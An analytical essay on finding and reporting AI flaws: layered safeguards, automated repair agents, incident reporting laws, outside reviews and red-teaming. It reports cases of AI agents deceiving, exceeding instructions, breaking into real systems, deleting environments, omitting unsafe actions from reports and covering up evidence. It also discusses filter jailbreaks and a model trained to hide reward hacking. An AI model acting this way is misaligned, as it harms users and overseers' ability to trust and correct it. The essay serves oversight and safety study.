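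This kind of head start ends when another developer catches up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests roughly how long the partners had. Most software maintainers were not partners, so they had to hope that someone else would search their code and tell them what they found.

OpenAI restricted training as well as release. In August it paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after further incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

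On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay. Both "shelved" and "delayed" are reasonable descriptions, because OpenAI dropped this version and later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

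Withholding a model protects the public from its everyday use, but the developer may still test and use it internally. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models with Critical abilities. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company went further and proposed written safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

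### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, some from immediate mistakes and others from latent flaws in design or management, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this model for AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a version with isolated environments during research, close monitoring of internal use and protections against misuse after release.

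If four layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. More get through if the layers share a weakness, as two AI checkers often do. The layers also protect less if an agent can try again after each failure and keep its progress whenever it gets past a layer. It then needs about ten tries per layer, or 40 in all, instead of 10,000. The layers' protection multiplies only if a caught attempt ends the run, or at least sends the agent back to the beginning.

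Layers can also make people careless. Suppose a clerk who checks refunds misses one error in 100, and the shop adds a filter that misses one in ten. Together they should miss one in 1,000. But if the clerk comes to rely on the filter and starts missing one in ten, the shop is back to missing one in 100. If the clerk misses one in five, the shop misses one in 50, twice as many as before it added the filter.

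Perrow's objection, that a safeguard can interact with the rest of the system in unforeseen ways, is much stronger against some safeguards than others. People can work out in advance what a fixed limit on payments will do. The effects of an AI monitor that can interrupt other AI systems are far harder to predict, so the monitor has to prevent more harm to be worth adding.

### When agents do the repairs

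Automated repair is a hard case for the Swiss cheese model because the new layer can change the system it protects. The software engineer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents respond first when a service fails and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some companies will do this and that it will work in many cases. But the agents need permission to change live systems in order to repair them.

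Hochstein worries about faults that are too complex for AI agents to fix. The agents try to fix such a fault, make it worse and try again, so people get involved late. Those people then have to understand the original fault, everything the agents changed and what the agents are still doing, and may even have to fight the agents for control. In the Swiss cheese model, a failed repair only lets the fault through to the next layer. In Hochstein's scenario, it also weakens that layer, because the people there face a harder problem with less time.

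This is a forecast, and Hochstein does not describe a case in which it has happened. One precedent Hochstein cites, the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, is close. Software acting on false sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. There is also some evidence about AI agents. Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted the environment it was working in, and the agents that Jha and colleagues tested left about half of their unsafe actions out of their reports. A person taking over from such an agent would start with an incomplete account of what it had done.

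People can also make faults worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, so a comparison of agents with people has to include what agents do well. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year and its staff take an hour to fix each one, for a total of 1,000 hours of downtime. Agents fix 990 of the faults in five minutes each, or about 83 hours in total, but make the other ten worse. Downtime is still lower with agents unless those ten faults last more than about 92 hours on average.

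That calculation is too favourable to agents. One four-day outage usually does more harm than 96 separate one-hour outages, and staff who handle only ten faults a year, all of them severe, will be out of practice. Hochstein's argument is therefore persuasive about the worst outages, even if agents reduce the total.

Companies can keep much of the benefit of automated repair by letting agents make only reversible repairs and limiting the number of attempts. Staff also need a log that agents cannot edit and a quick way to withdraw their permissions. These precautions would not help with a fault that can only be repaired irreversibly, so a person should decide from the start how to handle it.

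### What slower release costs

In March 2025, OpenAI defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the company's position set a burden of proof that favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence could hardly exist before release for rare failures and slow harms.

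OpenAI is right that use reveals flaws that tests miss, as it did with the company's long-running model, but in that case a small group of monitored users was enough. The strongest case for wide release is that some flaws are so rare that only millions of uses would expose them, and others affect people unlike the early users. Even wide use can miss flaws, as it did for about three years with KataGo.

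A slow rollout is much more likely to be worth its cost if one failure can spread. Suppose a new drafting model would save the refund shop €2,000 a day. Using it for only a tenth of the shop's 10,000 daily refunds for 30 days gives up €54,000 of savings. The model would handle 30,000 refunds, which gives a 26 percent chance of revealing a flaw that appears once in 100,000 uses. If the shop thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model has such a flaw, the slow rollout has a 1.3 percent chance of catching it. Catching the flaw would have to save about €4.2 million for the slow rollout to break even. An occasional wrong refund could never cost that much, but a cascade that emptied the account might.

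Delaying a model like Mythos Preview also carries a safety risk, because people without access are left with software flaws it could have found. And if one developer waits, another may release a similar model. OpenAI says it will work for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Under such an agreement, developers would share the disadvantages of waiting, but they would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

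## Finding flaws sooner

Spending limits and slow releases reduce the damage a flaw can do, but somebody still has to find and repair it. That can take years, as a well-documented example from aviation shows. On 3 March 1991, a Boeing 737 rolled over while approaching Colorado Springs and crashed, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, could not determine why. In September 1994, another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people.

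In June 1996 the rudder of a third 737 swung hard to one side near Richmond, Virginia, but this time the pilots regained control. Investigators could interview them, examine an intact aircraft and compare its flight data with the two crashes. They concluded in 1999 that a valve had probably jammed and turned the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. In 2002, 34 years after the 737 began carrying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to replace the rudder control system within six years.

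To fix a flaw like this, people have to notice an anomaly, report it, investigate the cause, share the finding with everyone exposed, and repair every copy. Each of these steps has failed for some AI flaws.

| Step | How an AI flaw gets lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Normal use rarely triggers it | KataGo's users missed its weakness with rings for about three years |
| Reporting | The agent that caused the trouble leaves it out | Agents that met ordinary errors reported only about half of their unsafe actions |
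| Investigating | Staff see a sign but not its importance | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
| Sharing | Other organisations learn nothing they can use | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind an estimate of its own progress |
| Repairing | Copies and successors keep the flaw | GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward for goblins |

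If each of five steps passes on four flaws in five, only about a third of flaws reach the end. Making any one step pass on every flaw would raise that to 41 percent, so better detection alone achieves less than one might hope.

### What an incident report has to contain

Investigators can seldom find the cause of an incident from a description of the harm alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three kinds. System factors are choices that developers make before anyone uses the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent, such as the task, the tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like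 mind.

The refund shop's accident had all three. The drafting model could not handle decimal commas, the shop had just started selling in Germany, and the model read 49,90 as 4,990. If someone reported only an excessive refund, dozens of other causes could explain it, including fraud.

Ezell and colleagues want each report to give the exact version of the model and its software, the settings needed to rerun it, the tools it could use, and a log with private details removed. Developers should keep much more for investigators who ask, including every input and output of each component, the model's written reasoning, a record of changes between versions, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. With these records, an investigator at the shop could see that the approving model took its price from the summary. Rerunning the lamp order with a decimal point would confirm the cause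 in minutes. Written reasoning is less dependable evidence because it does not always reflect what determined a model's action.

Publicly known flaws often come with much less information. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed this flaw, called EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories did not explain why the model followed the instructions. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the fix was adequate, and a company building a similar email assistant would not know what to change.

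Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Thirty days is long enough for a flaw like GPT-4o's flattery, but not for one that takes six months to surface. Keeping all logs for years would expose many private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage mainly where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

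### Near misses in aviation and in AI

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had not heard the warning, made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days and the event involved no crime or accident. The system has received more than two million reports. The NTSB investigates accidents separately. It can only make recommendations, so it has no rules of its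 own to defend.

American flying became much safer in the following decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from near-miss reports, because aircraft, training and terrain warnings also improved. Individual cases like the 737 are better evidence that investigation helps, because the near miss gave investigators information they had not obtained from two crashes.

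Collecting data on near misses does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 of these cases they were much closer.

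A reporting system for AI would have to differ from aviation's. A pilot who nearly hits a ridge usually knows it and has a strong personal interest in preventing a repeat. An AI agent may leave a near miss out of its report, and there may have been no one watching, so AI developers would have to search logs as well as wait for voluntary reports. They also treat their training methods as trade secrets, and they replace models so quickly that an investigation may end after the model is no longer in use.

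AI investigators have a great advantage over air crash investigators because they can repeat an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 test runs. The Institute published its first account on 4 August, and it and Anthropic published deeper studies in October.

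METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing AI has to a shared record of near misses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to internal models and private information for it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done. The companies took part in this pilot voluntarily, and the rate of such incidents can't be calculated without a count of all the agents' work.

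### What the law requires

Three laws matter most for developers of the largest models, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Defined much as in California |
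| What developers must report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Stolen model weights or loss of control leading to death or injury, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | Similar to California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
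| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines to define "undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They also promise updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues examined the code's third draft, the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

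The public will see little of these reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and from 2027 will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

None of the three laws requires developers to report near misses in general. California's comes closest, because its deception category does not require injury. That category applies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Most of METR's 44 incidents would probably not qualify. Missing safeguards can also fall outside the laws' definitions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. If nobody was harmed as a result, none of the laws would clearly have made this a reportable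 incident. It became public through the company's own risk report.

It is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face would have to be reported. It injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage that California counts as catastrophic, so California would require a report only if the attack fell under its deception category. In Europe, a cyberattack could fall under the code's five-day deadline. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and about 95 percent of the attacking agents did not run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

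The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack and disclosed it the next day, which would meet every deadline in the table. The laws can shorten the time between recognising a flaw and reporting it, but they put little pressure on developers to discover flaws sooner, and a company that keeps poor logs will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

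### What outside investigators can learn

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate such behaviour. As The Decoder describes it, investigators should establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

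To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most convincing test would be to remove part of that data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower findings published sooner. Its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack was far shorter and did not cover the May training, so METR could describe what the agents did much better than it could explain why they were disposed to do it.

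Reviews of a company's safety claims are similarly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report for August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

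An ordinary reader could not have reached that last conclusion, and still cannot check it without the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. However, they could not investigate beyond the report, so they could assess its argument but not discover an incident it omitted.

In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR much closer access to its systems to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

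The review with deep access was more useful than the one with narrow access, even though it was published without most of its best evidence and the narrower one was published in full. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

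Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. Testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. That is correct, although Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself and so has an interest in the conclusion. Access alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and still let the tests continue. An outsider would have helped only with the authority to raise an alarm that the company could not quietly ignore.

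### Searching for flaws on purpose

Outside red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses, regularly find flaws. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and another later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there were.

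Rewards bring in more people to look for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get past a prototype filter on ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised filter to the public, and within a week four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. The revised filter blocked fewer harmless requests, so the two results can't be compared fairly, but they do suggest caution in treating an unclaimed reward as evidence that a filter is secure.

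Researchers can test how well people find flaws by planting one first. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide this aim, then gave four teams three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result supports METR's and Apollo's requests for access.

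Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI auditor, which found the root cause in 13 percent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42 percent. If investigations failed independently, at least one of only four would find the root cause 43 percent of the time, so the auditor's runs probably tended to fail in the same way. Auditors built on newer models should do better, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

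Automated audits can cover many records and still miss some. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for similar behaviour and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to gather the transcripts, and that the agent missed some. In August, preparing material for an outside review by METR helped staff notice the gap before METR had read anything, and they found a fourth incident from January.

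Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. Finding all four does not prove the search is reliable, because a search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find four independent ones about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

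Biologists have a method for estimating what two searches both missed. If one auditor finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is

60 × 50/30 = 100

The auditors have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 of an estimated 100 remain. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If there are another 100 flaws of a kind that neither auditor can detect, the estimated total is still 100, but the true total is 200. Two AI auditors with similar training could therefore agree closely and wrongly report that few flaws remained.

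The danger is greatest when a model audits itself or a closely related model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the models have no hidden flaw. A model can still sometimes recognise as harmful what it would do during a task. Mythos 5, for example, often condemned attacks like its own when asked about them separately. Human reviewers, simple software and models from other developers could each check a random sample of the transcripts that the AI auditor passed.

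An agent that can edit its own logs can defeat all of these searches. METR argued in October that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Attackers, competitors and lawsuits

Publishing a flaw can help people who want to exploit it, so software researchers usually tell the maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. That works less well for AI, since further training may not remove the flaw and nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. But a developer can reveal which safeguard failed, how often and under what conditions without publishing the prompt that got past it, and can give the details privately to others with the same weakness. Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because an attacker may find it independently, just as a second team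 of researchers independently found Heartbleed.

Companies also worry about helping competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. The worry has some basis. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Letting a trusted outsider see everything is a reasonable compromise, as long as the outsider can tell people how much of the case the public must take on trust.

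Lawsuits are the harder problem because a memo recording that staff saw a warning may help engineers prevent the next accident but may also help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. This may help explain which incidents become public. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that we know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked another company. The Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents also affected outsiders, who might have revealed them anyway. Companies did share purely internal cases among METR's 44 incidents, but under an arrangement that limited what became public.

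American aviation law separates investigating accidents from assigning blame. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue and rely on the underlying facts. An AI version could protect companies that promptly report near misses, while leaving them fully liable for harm. This protection might do less to encourage reporting by a company that fears a lawsuit worth billions than by a pilot who fears losing a licence. It would work better alongside a duty to keep logs, because companies could then no longer reduce their legal risk by deliberately staying ignorant of problems.
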